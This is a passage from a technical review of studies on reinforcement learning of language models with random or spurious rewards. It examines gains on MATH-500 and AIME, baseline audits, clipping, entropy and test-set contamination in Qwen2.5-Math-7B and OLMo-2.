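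The effect was also smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random and wrong-answer rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the release of every model in the study, correct rewards were clearly better, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On a test this small, 4.5 points is little more than one problem. Shao and colleagues suggest that the 2025 problems are less like the model's pretraining data, so training has less existing knowledge to draw out. Another possible explanation is that the model had memorised older test problems, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found no stable gain from random or wrong rewards on uncontaminated problems.

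### Code reasoning

Shao and colleagues read the model's answers to find out what the training had changed. Before any reinforcement learning, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it wrote down what it predicted the code would print. The paper calls this "code reasoning". On one problem about the distance between two points, the predicted output matched the true value to 14 decimal places.

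This model's answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they did not. (The paper also gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) After training with format or wrong-answer rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards, the share rose more slowly and reached 95.6%.

Correct rewards had a different effect. Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 problems by whether the model used code before training and after 150 steps. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

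| Before → after | Correct rewards: problems | Correct rewards: net newly solved | Random rewards: problems | Random rewards: net newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 165 | +14 | 268 | −9 |
| Code → words | 160 | +32 | 57 | +7 |
| Words → code | 72 | +36 | 142 | +64 |
| Words → words | 103 | +62 | 33 | +16 |
| All | 500 | +144 | 500 | +78 |

With random rewards, 64 of the 78 additional solutions came from problems on which the model switched from words to code. With correct rewards, the use of code had fallen to 47% by step 150, and the largest gain came on problems that the model answered in words both times. The scores therefore rose in partly different ways, so subtracting the 21.4-point gain with random rewards from the 29.1-point gain with correct rewards does not separate what the two gains have in common from what correct rewards added.

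A correlation between code and accuracy doesn't prove that code causes the improvement, so the team also got the models to write code directly, by making each one begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Answers with code, normal prompt | Score, normal prompt | Score, Python opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
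| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 15.2% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points without any training. When training rewarded every answer that contained the word "python", more than 99% of this model's answers used code within 20 steps. Both Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much from this training as from the prompt, while the other models showed limited improvement.

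The Python opening probably affects more than how often the model writes code. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, so writing it more often can hardly explain a loss of 19.4 points.

Code reasoning explains only part of the gain from random rewards. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had used code on every problem and kept its original 60.9% accuracy when using code, it would have gained 11.5 points, a little over half of the actual 21.4. Some of the rest may come from less repetition, since these models often get stuck repeating the same text. Shao and colleagues tested this by rewarding any answer that did not repeat a string more than ten times. This raised the scores of both Qwen2.5-Math models, but again did little for the other models or made them worse.

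When answers had to avoid Python to earn a reward, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The wrong-answer reward helped as much as before on MATH-500 but less on AMC and AIME, and correct rewards still produced gains. OLMo2-7B-SFT is worse at math when it writes code. The format reward alone had lowered its score, but the model gained 8.9 points when the reward also required avoiding Python.

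These experiments are good evidence that a model can score much higher by more often using a method it already has. They fit the sharpening view, although the sharpening here did not depend on which answers were right.

### The audit of baselines

If a paper underestimates the untrained model's score, it overstates the gain from training. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) audited seven widely shared papers, including the one that proposed training on one example, three that rewarded a model for its own confidence, and *Spurious Rewards*. The audit compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the score in Qwen's official reports or in independent tests. Most of the papers had reported much too low a score for the untrained model. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did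 when tested properly.

*Spurious Rewards* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The auditors compared this with the 64.3% reported in Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, which Prabhu co-wrote. Two papers from other groups had measured 63.6% and 64.8%. If 64.3% is the right starting score and the final scores are correct, random rewards raised the score by 6.5 points instead of 21.4, and correct rewards raised it by 14.2 instead of 29.1. The model trained on the format reward would have finished slightly below its starting score.

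*Do Recent LLM-RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary of the audit, describes the suspected faults in other papers. One of the papers on confidence used an answer format that the untrained model did not follow. With the usual boxed format, the untrained model scored higher than the trained one. Another paper tested Qwen3 models at temperature 0, which Qwen's own documentation advises against.

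### What moves an untrained model's score

The 15-point disagreement is not unusual. The same untrained model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, has received all of the following scores on MATH-500.

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen's default prompt (Shao and colleagues) | 49.4% |
| The words "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% |
| A prompt from the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' own evaluation | 64.3% |
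| A paragraph of meaningless placeholder text before the question | 68.8% |
| Temperature of 0.25 (Karan and Du) | 69.0% |
| One worked example in the prompt | 75.4% |

For comparison, the model scored 70.8% after 300 steps of training on random rewards.

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so the wording around a problem affects what kind of solution it writes and whether it ends with an answer the grading program can read. With Qwen's default prompt, the program could read only 78.9% of the answers. If the rest had been readable and correct at the same rate, the score would have been about 62.6%, close to the figure the auditors prefer. But readability doesn't fully explain the difference in scores, because the "Math Problem:" prompt produced fewer readable answers (72.1%) and still scored higher.

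The placeholder text was "Lorem ipsum", the imitation Latin that designers use to fill a page. It contains no information about math or the required format, yet it raised the score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as random rewards did. Shao and colleagues found this themselves and say that other irrelevant prompts do not always help, so the result is better evidence that this model's score is unstable than that irrelevant prompts reliably raise it.

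Scores also depend on the program that extracts and checks answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points. They also cite an audit in which four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the answer key.

Lowering the temperature can raise or lower a model's score. In Karan and Du's tests, lowering it to 0.25 raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by almost 20 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that nine models already trained to reason did better at higher temperatures. The models' accuracy varied by up to 15 points across temperatures from 0 to 1. No single setting is fair to every model, so Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best one for each.

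Length limits also vary widely between papers. Oat-Zero was tested with 3,000 tokens per answer and DeepScaleR with 32,768. A short limit especially hurts models that repeat themselves. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found repetition in up to 20% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 and 40% of the 1.5-billion-parameter version's, compared with about 2% for a small Llama model.

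The same paper tested the simplest remedy, showing the model what a finished solution looks like. Putting the paper's one training example in the prompt, with no training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500 and from 22.4% to 37.4% on average over six benchmarks. Training on that example raised the six-benchmark average further. The paper concludes that much, but not all, of the gain from one-example training comes from fixing the format.

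### Would the trained models also score higher?

A commenter on LessWrong pointed out a gap in the audit. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu replaced the starting score but kept the trained model's score from the original paper. If their preferred evaluation adds 15 points to every model, trained or not, the gain is as large as before. Settling this requires testing both models in the same way. The auditors agreed, but said that as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. Their main point, they added, was that if different sampling settings can raise accuracy just as well, it is doubtful that the training improved reasoning.

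Shao and colleagues came closest to answering the audit in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, which says that the results hold across several prompts and links to released models. They did not reply point by point. In an experiment described in their paper's appendix, they repeated the training with five different prompts, using the same prompt for training and testing each time. Models trained with the default prompt, the "Math Problem:" prompt and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt ended with similar scores.

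That result supports the auditors' position on the size of the gain. The SimpleRL-Zoo prompt raises the untrained model's score by almost 14 points but leaves the trained model's score about the same, so training already provides most of the improvement that the better prompt does. If the model trained on random rewards scores about 70.8% with either prompt, its gain from training is about 21 points with the default prompt and between 7 and 8 with the better one.

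Random rewards produce 74% of the gain from correct rewards if the baseline is 49.4%, but only 46% if it is 64.3%. The claim that random rewards nearly match correct ones therefore depends on using the lower baseline. The model trained on correct rewards scores 7.7 points higher than the one trained on random rewards whichever baseline is used.

### Variation between runs

A score can also change even if the method stays the same. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each of their nine models 20 times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random draws in sampling. Accuracy typically varied by 5 to 15 percentage points, and it varied most on the two small contest sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Running the same model on five computing clusters with different hardware changed AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs on such small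 tests.

In a retest of published models under uniform conditions, reinforcement learning gave distilled models little or no statistically significant gain. It gave clearer gains to base models such as Qwen2.5-Math, but these models often still scored below the ordinary instruction-tuned versions.

Sampling noise of this kind can't explain the main result in *Spurious Rewards*. On 500 problems with a score near 50%, the standard error of a single run is at most about 2 points, far less than the 21-point gain. Noise is a more serious concern for the AIME results, even though Shao and colleagues averaged eight attempts per problem.

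The evidence that random rewards raise scores is weaker when the training is repeated, rather than just the test. In 2025 Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with random rewards and four algorithms. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, closely follow the true gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the expected reward. With a random reward no such direction exists, because every model has the same expected reward. As theory predicts, these two algorithms left the score flat with random rewards and raised it with correct ones.

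The other two algorithms were PPO and GRPO, whose shortcuts, such as clipping, can make the update deviate from the true gradient. With random rewards, both could change the score considerably, but not in a consistent direction. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

Shao and colleagues had also tried several seeds and reported that GRPO with clipping improved the model consistently, while runs without clipping improved or declined by chance. The two groups disagree about how reliable the gain is. Chen, Li and colleagues also doubt its reliability, because in their own random-reward runs this model sometimes got worse with clipping and often improved without it. Random rewards can produce a large gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it takes many training runs to measure how often they do.

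Shao and colleagues have since become more explicit about what the gain means. In the June 2025 abstract, they suggested that the training "must somehow be surfacing useful reasoning representations" from pretraining. In the February 2026 revision, they kept the 21.4-point figure but wrote that gains from random rewards can arise on Qwen models without reflecting "genuine capability improvements". The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, includes a plain-language summary recommending *Spurious Rewards*-style training as a control. A researcher testing a new reward would also train the same model on a meaningless one and report both scores.

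## Why a reward with no information can raise scores

When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by coin flip, its MATH-500 score rose by 7 to 21 points, depending on the prompt used to measure the starting score. Such rewards should not improve a model at math, because their pushes on each rollout cancel on average. Suppose the four rollouts in a GRPO group receive the rewards 1, 0, 1 and 0, which give them advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. The rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1 are just as likely and reverse every sign. The pushes cancel even when most of the answers are correct, because a correct answer is as likely to be penalised as rewarded.

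The model still moves even when the average push is zero. The main random-reward run made 2,400 updates (300 steps of eight), and nearly all of them changed the weights. Someone who takes 2,400 steps, flipping a coin each time to choose left or right, will on average end at the starting point but will typically finish about 49 steps away from it. A training run can drift in the same way and improve by luck. Researchers have looked for something that gives the drift a direction, examining GRPO's clipping rule, the starting model's accuracy, and abilities that model has but rarely uses.

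### How clipping could favour old habits

Shao and colleagues worked out what clipping, at the usual limit of 20%, does to a token when the rewards are random.

| Token's new probability ÷ old probability | Push from rewarded rollouts | Push from penalised rollouts | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Up | Down | Zero |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

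Clipping therefore pulls a token back whenever its probability has moved too far. The limits are proportional to the old probability, so a token at 0.85 (upper limit 1.02) can rise to 1 without being pulled back, while a token at 0.02 is pulled back once it passes 0.024. Shao and colleagues infer that already likely tokens become more likely and the model does more of what it already did. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B this includes writing code, which is correlated with correct answers, while other models lack an equally useful behavior.

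The example follows one token and leaves out the others. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15. The common token can rise only if the rare one falls. By the same formula, clipping pushes the rare token back up once it drops below 0.12, which pushes the common one back down once it passes 0.88. Clipping also pushes the rare token down once it passes 0.18, when the common one has fallen to 0.82. The common token can therefore move 0.03 in either direction before clipping pushes it back, so the derivation alone does not show that common tokens gain, and that claim depends on the experiments.

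Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They deleted it from the code, raised the number of rollouts used in each update from 128 to 1,024, or cut the number generated per batch from 1,024 to 128. The last two methods leave one update per batch instead of eight, so clipping never takes effect. In the runs with clipping, the average probability of the tokens in the model's answers rose along with the score. Without clipping, that probability stayed about level, and scores did not meaningfully improve on average across random seeds.

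The single-update runs don't isolate the effect of clipping, because they also made one-eighth as many updates per step, so 650 of their steps contain as many updates as about 81 ordinary steps. Averaging over 1,024 rollouts also makes each update less noisy. These runs therefore removed much of the random drift along with the clipping. Deleting the clipping rule keeps the number of updates the same. In that version, scores varied widely between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy by chance.

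In June 2025, Shao and colleagues called the clipping account a conjecture and left the exact mechanism to later work. In their February 2026 revision of the abstract, they present clipping as the explanation.

### Gains without clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues had meanwhile disputed this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (ICLR 2026). In their runs, scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. These runs used the same model, problems, group size, learning rate and clipping limit. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

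Chen and colleagues also proved that, with their settings, the ordinary training term is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes to it. They conclude that clipping cannot supply a meaningful learning signal. The bound is weak evidence for this, because under random rewards the ordinary term has no consistent direction, so its cumulative effect grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A correction one-seventeenth as large that consistently pointed the same way would match that effect after 17², or about 290, updates, far fewer than the 2,400 in the original run. The bound does not rule out such a correction, so the training runs are better evidence for their conclusion.

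Chen and colleagues also tested a non-Qwen model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the updates became enormous and the score collapsed. With clipping, the model improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and did not collapse. They conclude that clipping mainly keeps training stable.

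The Llama result shows that the gains also occur outside Qwen's math models, but it does not show what improved. The Llama model reasons at length, and its rollouts were limited to 8,192 tokens. As in the pass@k comparisons, some of the gain could come from finishing more answers before the limit.

### What clipping does to entropy

The two groups agree that clipping makes the model's output less varied. In Chen and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

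Random updates can change average entropy even when they are equally likely to push the model in either direction. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with 0.4, and a random update is equally likely to double or halve the odds of the first. Its probability becomes either 0.75 or about 0.43, and entropy falls from 0.67 to an average of 0.62. If the first answer starts at 0.9, the same update takes it to about 0.95 or 0.82, and average entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.34. Chen and colleagues derive that, for two options and small updates without clipping, entropy falls on average if the more likely option has a probability below 0.824 and rises if it is above that. A model that is confident about most of its tokens can therefore become less confident under random rewards.

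Lower entropy could explain a higher score. In Karan and Du's tests, sampling at a low temperature, which also makes the output less varied, was enough to raise this model's score by almost 20 points. If clipping has a similar effect during training, some of the improvement requires no information about which answers are right.

But this cannot be the whole explanation, because scores also improved in unclipped runs while entropy rose. Lower entropy also doesn't always help. When Chen and colleagues replaced the training problems with harder ones from past AIME contests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fluctuated for 20 epochs with little improvement, and in one run the model became confident but did worse. The distilled Llama model and the larger QwQ-32B improved early in training on the same problems. Concentrating probability on a model's most likely answers raises its score only where those answers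 tend to be right. Methods that lower entropy deliberately have the same problem.

### Does a stronger model suffer less?

Chen and colleagues' own explanation starts from the mistakes that random rewards make. A coin flip can reward a wrong rollout (a false reward) or fail to reward a correct one (a missed reward). They define "damage" as the loss, compared with accurate rewards, in the total push towards correct rollouts. In a group of G rollouts of which n_c are correct, the expected damage is

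n_c(G − n_c) / G

They argue that stronger models suffer less damage and are therefore more likely to improve. The formula supports this only for models that are right more than half the time, because swapping the numbers of correct and wrong rollouts doesn't change its result. The table shows the results for groups of 16.

| Correct rollouts | Expected damage | False rewards, average | Missed rewards, average | Groups with more false than missed rewards |
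|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 96% |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 40% |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1% |

The expected damage is the same for a model that gets 4 out of 16 right as for one that gets 12 right. Only the mix of missed and false rewards differs. Chen and colleagues prove that when most rollouts are correct, most of the damage occurs in groups with more missed rewards than false ones.

This favours strong models only if false rewards do more harm than missed ones, and the definition of damage already accounts for the harm of each. With 12 correct rollouts, each false reward adds 0.75 to the damage and each missed reward adds 0.25, so the two false rewards add 1.5 in total, as do the six missed ones. The split is even for any number of correct rollouts. Missed rewards also do harm, since GRPO gives an unrewarded correct answer a negative advantage and makes it less likely.

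More basically, the damage model can explain why some models have less to lose from random rewards, but not why a model improves. With accurate rewards, the total push towards correct rollouts is n_c(G − n_c)/G, which equals the expected damage. The two therefore cancel whatever the model's accuracy, and random rewards on average push correct answers neither up nor down.

It does better at explaining how much scores fluctuate. The variance of the damage is n_c(G − n_c)/4G, which is largest when half the rollouts are correct. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that scores moved more smoothly for models starting near 70% than for those near 50%. The formula also implies that a model at 30% should be as steady as one at 70%, so accuracy alone cannot explain why strong models improve.

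### Same rollouts, same rewards, different models

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues look for the cause in the starting model and the wording of the prompt. They define a model's reachability as the highest average score it can reach with a stated set of training methods and a given budget. Two models with equal scores can differ in reachability. Training a model on random rewards measures one part of its reachability, the improvement possible without feedback on correctness.

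Rewarding answers by coin flip gives the model no feedback about whether they are correct. If two training runs have the same random draws but different answer keys, the models write the same rollouts, receive the same coin flips and make the same updates. Changing the key therefore cannot change the result, so any gain must come from the model, the prompts and chance.

To isolate the model's contribution, they used two saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. One came from the end of pretraining, and the other had a further 5 billion tokens of mid-training, which uses more carefully chosen and task-focused text. Each version generated a set of rollouts, and they then trained both versions on each set with identical random rewards. They tested the models on 200 arithmetic word problems built from templates.

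| Version that wrote the rollouts | Version trained | Starting score | Average gain in points | Best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each set of rollouts, both versions learned from the same false and missed rewards, so differences in damage cannot explain their different results. Mao and colleagues note that this does not refute Chen and colleagues, whose analysis concerns models learning from their own fresh rollouts. But it shows that the accuracy of the rollouts is not enough to predict the gain.

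The rollouts from the mid-training version provide much better evidence for this than the others. With the pretraining version's rollouts, a single run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points of average gain. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average, slightly less than the weaker version did. With the mid-training version's rollouts, the average gain is still nearly 12 points without the best run.

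### Training on meaningless questions

Training with a random reward might raise scores because the model learns something from the training problems themselves. Mao and colleagues tested this with OLMo-2 after 50 billion tokens of mid-training, when it scored 20.5% on the arithmetic test. They replaced the question in each prompt but kept the instruction, which asks the model to solve a math problem, show its reasoning and put a number on the last line. In another version, they replaced the entire prompt with random tokens. The table gives scores after 500 updates with random rewards.

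| Training prompt | Runs | Average score | Best score | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and real math questions | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and math questions with the words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction and unrelated general-knowledge questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
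| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

One model reached 68.5% after training on strings of random tokens with random rewards, so neither the problems nor the rewards could have taught it arithmetic. Without the instruction, every run scored between 14.5% and 23% at every check. Training still changed the weights in these runs, by a broadly similar amount.

The average score fell in four of the five conditions, and the largest drop came with real math questions. The instruction made the results more varied, with a few large gains and many collapses, but did not make the model better on average.

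A likely reason follows from Mao and colleagues' mathematics. Random rewards produce an average update of zero for every prompt, but the spread of the updates depends on what the model writes in response. A prompt that asks for a solution probably leads the model to write something like one, so the random rewards change how it writes solutions, for better or worse. When the prompt is pure noise, the model writes other text, and the rewards change how it writes that instead. Mao and colleagues report a similar contrast in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also cite an experiment by Clay and colleagues in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were math problems but hardly at all when they came from ordinary chats.

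### Three stages of training response

Mao and colleagues then compared correct and random rewards at 37 points in OLMo-2's training, 25 in pretraining and 12 in mid-training. They describe three stages.

- **Dormant.** After 34 billion tokens, neither reward helped. The average gains were 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones.
- **Receptive.** By the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised the average score by 79.5 points from a start of 2.5%. Random rewards raised it by 4.3.
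- **Autodidactic**, or self-taught. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards raised the average by 26.8 points from a start of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

The start of the receptive stage is the best evidence that a model's potential can grow before its score does. OLMo-2 scored 3.5% after both 462 billion and 839 billion tokens of training. Four runs with correct rewards then raised the earlier version's score to an average of about 5% and the later version's to about 31%.

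The evidence for the self-taught stage is much weaker. Across the 12 mid-training versions, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. Averaging the scores that Mao and colleagues publish for all 96 runs shows a rise from 18.5% to 22.2%, but 55 of the runs ended below their starting score. With correct rewards, nearly all of these versions reached almost 100%.

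Mid-training also included word problems similar to those on the test, so the model may have begun to respond to random rewards because it had just trained on such problems, rather than because its abilities had combined in some more general way. The stages came at different times for other tasks and models. In OLMo-3, large gains from random rewards appeared only late in mid-training, when four of eight runs gained more than 10 points. SmolLM2, a smaller model, never got beyond the receptive stage.

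A similar order appeared under supervised training, where the model could learn from full worked solutions earlier than from solutions with the numbers hidden. This suggests that the pattern does not depend on clipping or any other detail of GRPO, although the supervised and reinforcement learning runs had different budgets.

### What choosing the best run adds

Mao and colleagues' most striking figures, including the 68.5% and the 80.0%, are the best of many runs. The best score rises with the number of runs, just as pass@k rises with k. In the experiment with an instruction and random tokens, 4 of 32 runs gained more than 10 points. At that rate, a researcher has a 12.5% chance of seeing such a gain with one seed, a 66% chance with the best of 8 seeds, and a 99% chance with the best of 32.

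Choosing the best run also requires the answer key, which the random reward was supposed to exclude. Mao and colleagues show that picking one of N finished runs conveys at most log₂ N bits about the answers, or 3 bits for 8 runs and 5 for 32. They add that even a few bits can change the score greatly, since one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one.

The paper's definition of reachability avoids this problem by using the average over runs. The best run shows only whether a small change to the weights can make the model score well, which it clearly can for several mid-training versions. Finding that change still takes luck and a way to recognise it.

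A high score may reflect how the model presents its answers. The main checker accepts a correct number in several forms and otherwise takes the last number in the response. A stricter checker requires the number on its own line with the requested marker. All 15 random-reward runs that finished at 50% or above on the main checker scored below 50% on the strict one, and 11 scored zero.

The starting scores can also understate what a model can do. Some untrained models answer the question, then write a new question and start answering it, so the checker may read the wrong number. When Mao and colleagues cut off an OLMo-3 model's responses at the first sign of a new question, its score rose from 15.5% to 53%. A model that only learned to stop after its answer could therefore appear to have learned arithmetic. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism may be superficial and suggest measuring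 pass@k before and after training on random rewards, which would test whether the gains go beyond sharpening.

### Which findings conflict

Shao and colleagues contradict Chen and colleagues on how clipping affects Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores, although both used the same main settings. Their software and prompts may have differed, and this model is unusually sensitive to prompts. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because the results of Oertell and colleagues' GRPO runs depended heavily on the random seed.

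Mao and colleagues' runs show that clipping is not necessary for a gain, at least in OLMo-2. In an early set of 55 runs, clipping never took effect, yet some runs with random rewards still improved. In later experiments, it could have affected only about 0.24% of training steps. Clipping may still make gains more frequent in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where each batch of rollouts produces several updates.

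The results on Llama are compatible because they concern different models. The ordinary Llama models that Shao and colleagues tested did not benefit from random rewards, while the one that improved in Chen and colleagues' experiments had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The results on OLMo-2 also agree once we compare averages. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards did not help the finished OLMo2-7B, and Mao and colleagues found that the average score fell for the version from the end of mid-training.

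The findings on new arithmetic problems are harder to reconcile. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found no stable gain from random rewards on such problems, while some of Mao and colleagues' runs gained more than 60 points. Both results can be true, since the models differ and large gains in some runs don't amount to a stable gain. But those large gains mean that recalling memorised answers, the explanation in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), cannot account for every improvement under random rewards.

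Training with more random seeds would help most to settle the dispute over clipping. A fair test would be to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B several dozen times with clipping and several dozen times without it, using the same number of updates in every run, and compare the average scores.

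## Memorised test questions as an explanation

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have improved under random rewards because it had already memorised many of the test problems. MATH-500 comes from a dataset that has been public since 2021, and copies of its problems and solutions are widely available online. If Qwen's mathematical training data included those copies, the model could recall many of the solutions, though an unsuitable prompt might prevent this. Any training that moved it back towards its most likely outputs would then raise its score, whatever the rewards were. This would explain why wrong and random rewards worked, why the gains shrank on AIME 2025, and why most Llama and OLMo models, which had not memorised the problems, did not improve.

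### Finishing a question from its opening

In July 2025, *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested for contamination by giving models only the beginning of a problem and letting them continue. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n > 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question word for word and then worked out the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

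The completion is evidence that the model had seen the problem, because mathematical skill alone would not reveal that the question is about 2^24. It does not prove that the model had memorised the answer, because this model could easily calculate it. The number is a perfect nth power whenever n divides 24, and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. The model may have seen the question without a solution, or seen both and remembered only the question.

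The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The last two benchmarks are newer than both models. A model can predict how some problems end without having seen them before. Given the first 80% of each problem's text, Llama correctly completed the text of 3 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. But this kind of prediction cannot explain a gap as large as the one on MATH-500.

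Qwen has no general advantage at completing text. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 12.5% of the questions exactly, and a Llama model completed 19.9%.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers are the strongest sign that it remembers more than the wording of the questions. Given the full questions, it averaged 18.3% on AIME 2024 and 6.9% on AIME 2025. Given only the first 40% of each question, it still averaged 14.2% on AIME 2024 but scored zero on AIME 2025. It could be recalling the rest of the question and then solving it, but that is less likely for hard contest problems than for the 2^24 example.

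*Reasoning or Memorization?* also compares answers on MATH-500, where Qwen got 53.6% right from partial questions and Llama got 2.4%. This comparison is much less informative, because Llama got only 1.6% right even when given the full questions.

### Random rewards on newly generated problems

The researchers then trained models on problems that no model could have memorised. They used a program to generate arithmetic expressions with up to 20 operations on whole numbers between 0 and 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The experiments used expressions with 5 or 10 operations, with 700 of each length for training and 300 for testing.

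The answers are often long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592, so a reward for exact matches would almost never be paid. The "correct" reward therefore gave partial credit:

1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

where a is the model's answer and b the true one. (The actual formula adds a small constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero.) For the example above, an answer of 8586 earns almost full credit and 8580 earns about half.

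With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains, which the researchers attribute to the model learning the answer format. These gains faded when the expressions grew from 5 operations to 10. Inverted rewards, given for wrong answers instead of right ones, quickly ruined the model's performance.

The researchers conclude that memory, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500, since a strong model should also have improved on clean problems. But a model that is good at contest math need not be good at long decimal arithmetic, and Qwen's accuracy fell as the number of operations grew. The experiment also changed the training problems, test problems and scoring together. AIME 2024 and 2025 are a closer comparison because they have the same format and similar difficulty. Shao and colleagues'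 spurious rewards did help much less on the 2025 problems.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) tested random rewards on simpler generated arithmetic with one to three operations. The rewards also failed to improve the starting model and often made it worse. The study used small instruction-tuned models, which have less to gain from learning a format.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports using random rewards to check the model's training data for test problems. No benchmark score rose, and the developers took this as a sign that they had removed the test problems. This is weak evidence of clean data, since random rewards often fail to raise scores for other reasons.

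### Looking for the memory inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, a January 2026 study later presented at ICML, looked for memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It compared the model with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards and released. The study labelled a problem "leaked" if the model answered it incorrectly before this training and correctly afterwards, and "stable" if the model answered it correctly both times.

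This definition assumes part of the conclusion. A problem can also turn from wrong to right by luck, or because the model has learned to present its answer properly. In the study's later tests, the untrained model got 78% of the "leaked" MATH-500 problems right, even though they were selected because that model had got them wrong.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28 layers, which process the text one after another. Each contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which many researchers believe stores much of a model's knowledge. The team copied the untrained MLP weights back into selected layers of the trained model and measured accuracy on the "leaked" problems.

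| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78% | 50% |
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |

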